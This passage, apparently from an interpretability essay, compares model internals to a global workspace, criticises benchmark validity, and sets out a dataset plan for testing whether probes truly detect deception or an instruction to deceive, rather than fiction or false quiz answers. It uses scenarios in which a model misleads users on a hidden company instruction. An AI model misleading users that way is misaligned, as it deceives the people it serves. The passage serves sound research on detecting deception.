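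The J-space can be described more modestly as a shared format for intermediate results, in which the model stores ideas it could put into words. This explains the replacements without assuming separate specialized processes or a competition to enter. The term "global workspace" adds a comparison with people, and the experiments support parts of that comparison and leave others open. The results also don't show whether Claude has experiences, as noted in Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small part of the work on an open model.

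### Better access, same vocabulary

Researchers can record a model's activity exactly, change any part of it, and run the model on thousands of tasks without fatigue. Dehaene and Naccache describe replacing the content of a thought as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". These advantages remove most of the noise that makes brain data hard to interpret, and they let researchers test causes directly.

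Full access to a language model does not show researchers which task measures which concept. *How emotions affect LLMs*, from the Luo Lab at Stanford, notes that every component of a model can be inspected, but how the components work together remains unclear. Researchers also have less behavior to go on than they do with people. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that we judge what people believe partly by what they do, such as whether they buy the shares they recommend. The kind of language model they studied only produces text, and the wording of the prompt always affects that text.

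Thousands of tasks are useful only if they measure what researchers say they do. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. It found weaknesses in how developers defined the abilities they wanted to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. A model may fail a reasoning benchmark, for example, because it gives the right answer in the wrong format. This is another case of task impurity, and a probe trained on such results would have the same problem.

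### A test plan for probes

Researchers can test whether a probe is correctly named by choosing datasets on which probes for the rival concepts should respond differently. In the plan below, any instruction to deceive comes from the company running the model, and the user doesn't know about it. A tick means that a probe for that column's concept should respond.

| Dataset | False statement | Instruction to deceive | Attempt to mislead | Fiction |
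|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie told on instruction | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| True answer despite the instruction | | ✓ | | |
| False statement the user requests for a quiz | ✓ | | | |
| Misleading but true answer, without an instruction | | | ✓ | |
| False statement by a character in a story | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| True statement by a character in a story | | | | ✓ |
| Ordinary honest answer | | | | |

A study that uses only the first and last rows cannot distinguish the first three concepts, for the same reason that a single brain contrast has several possible explanations. With all seven rows, each concept predicts a different pattern. A probe that responds only to the first two rows detects the instruction, whatever it is called. Mixed patterns are also likely, and researchers could estimate how much each concept contributes to the probe's score.

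Each row should include several topics, formats and lengths, and both positive and negated sentences. The researchers should choose the threshold on ordinary conversations before they see the test results, and leave whole datasets out of training. They should also write down beforehand which rows they expect to activate the probe, since almost any pattern can seem reasonable afterwards. If the probe passes, steering along its direction should change how often the model misleads people, without equally changing how often it writes fiction or invents false statements for a quiz.

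The row for misleading but true answers is the hardest to fill, because the label depends on what the model is trying to do. Smith and colleagues suggest checking how a model behaves in closely related situations. If it stops giving the misleading answer once the user already knows the facts, an attempt to mislead explains the answer better than habit does. Without such evidence, researchers should report the results for that row separately.

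The same approach would work for the "terrified" vector. A user who cheerfully describes taking an overdose is in danger but not afraid, someone frightened of a harmless spider is afraid but not in danger, and someone filling in a long tax form is doing something unpleasant that involves neither fear nor danger. If the vector responded to the overdose and not to the spider, "danger" would be the better name.
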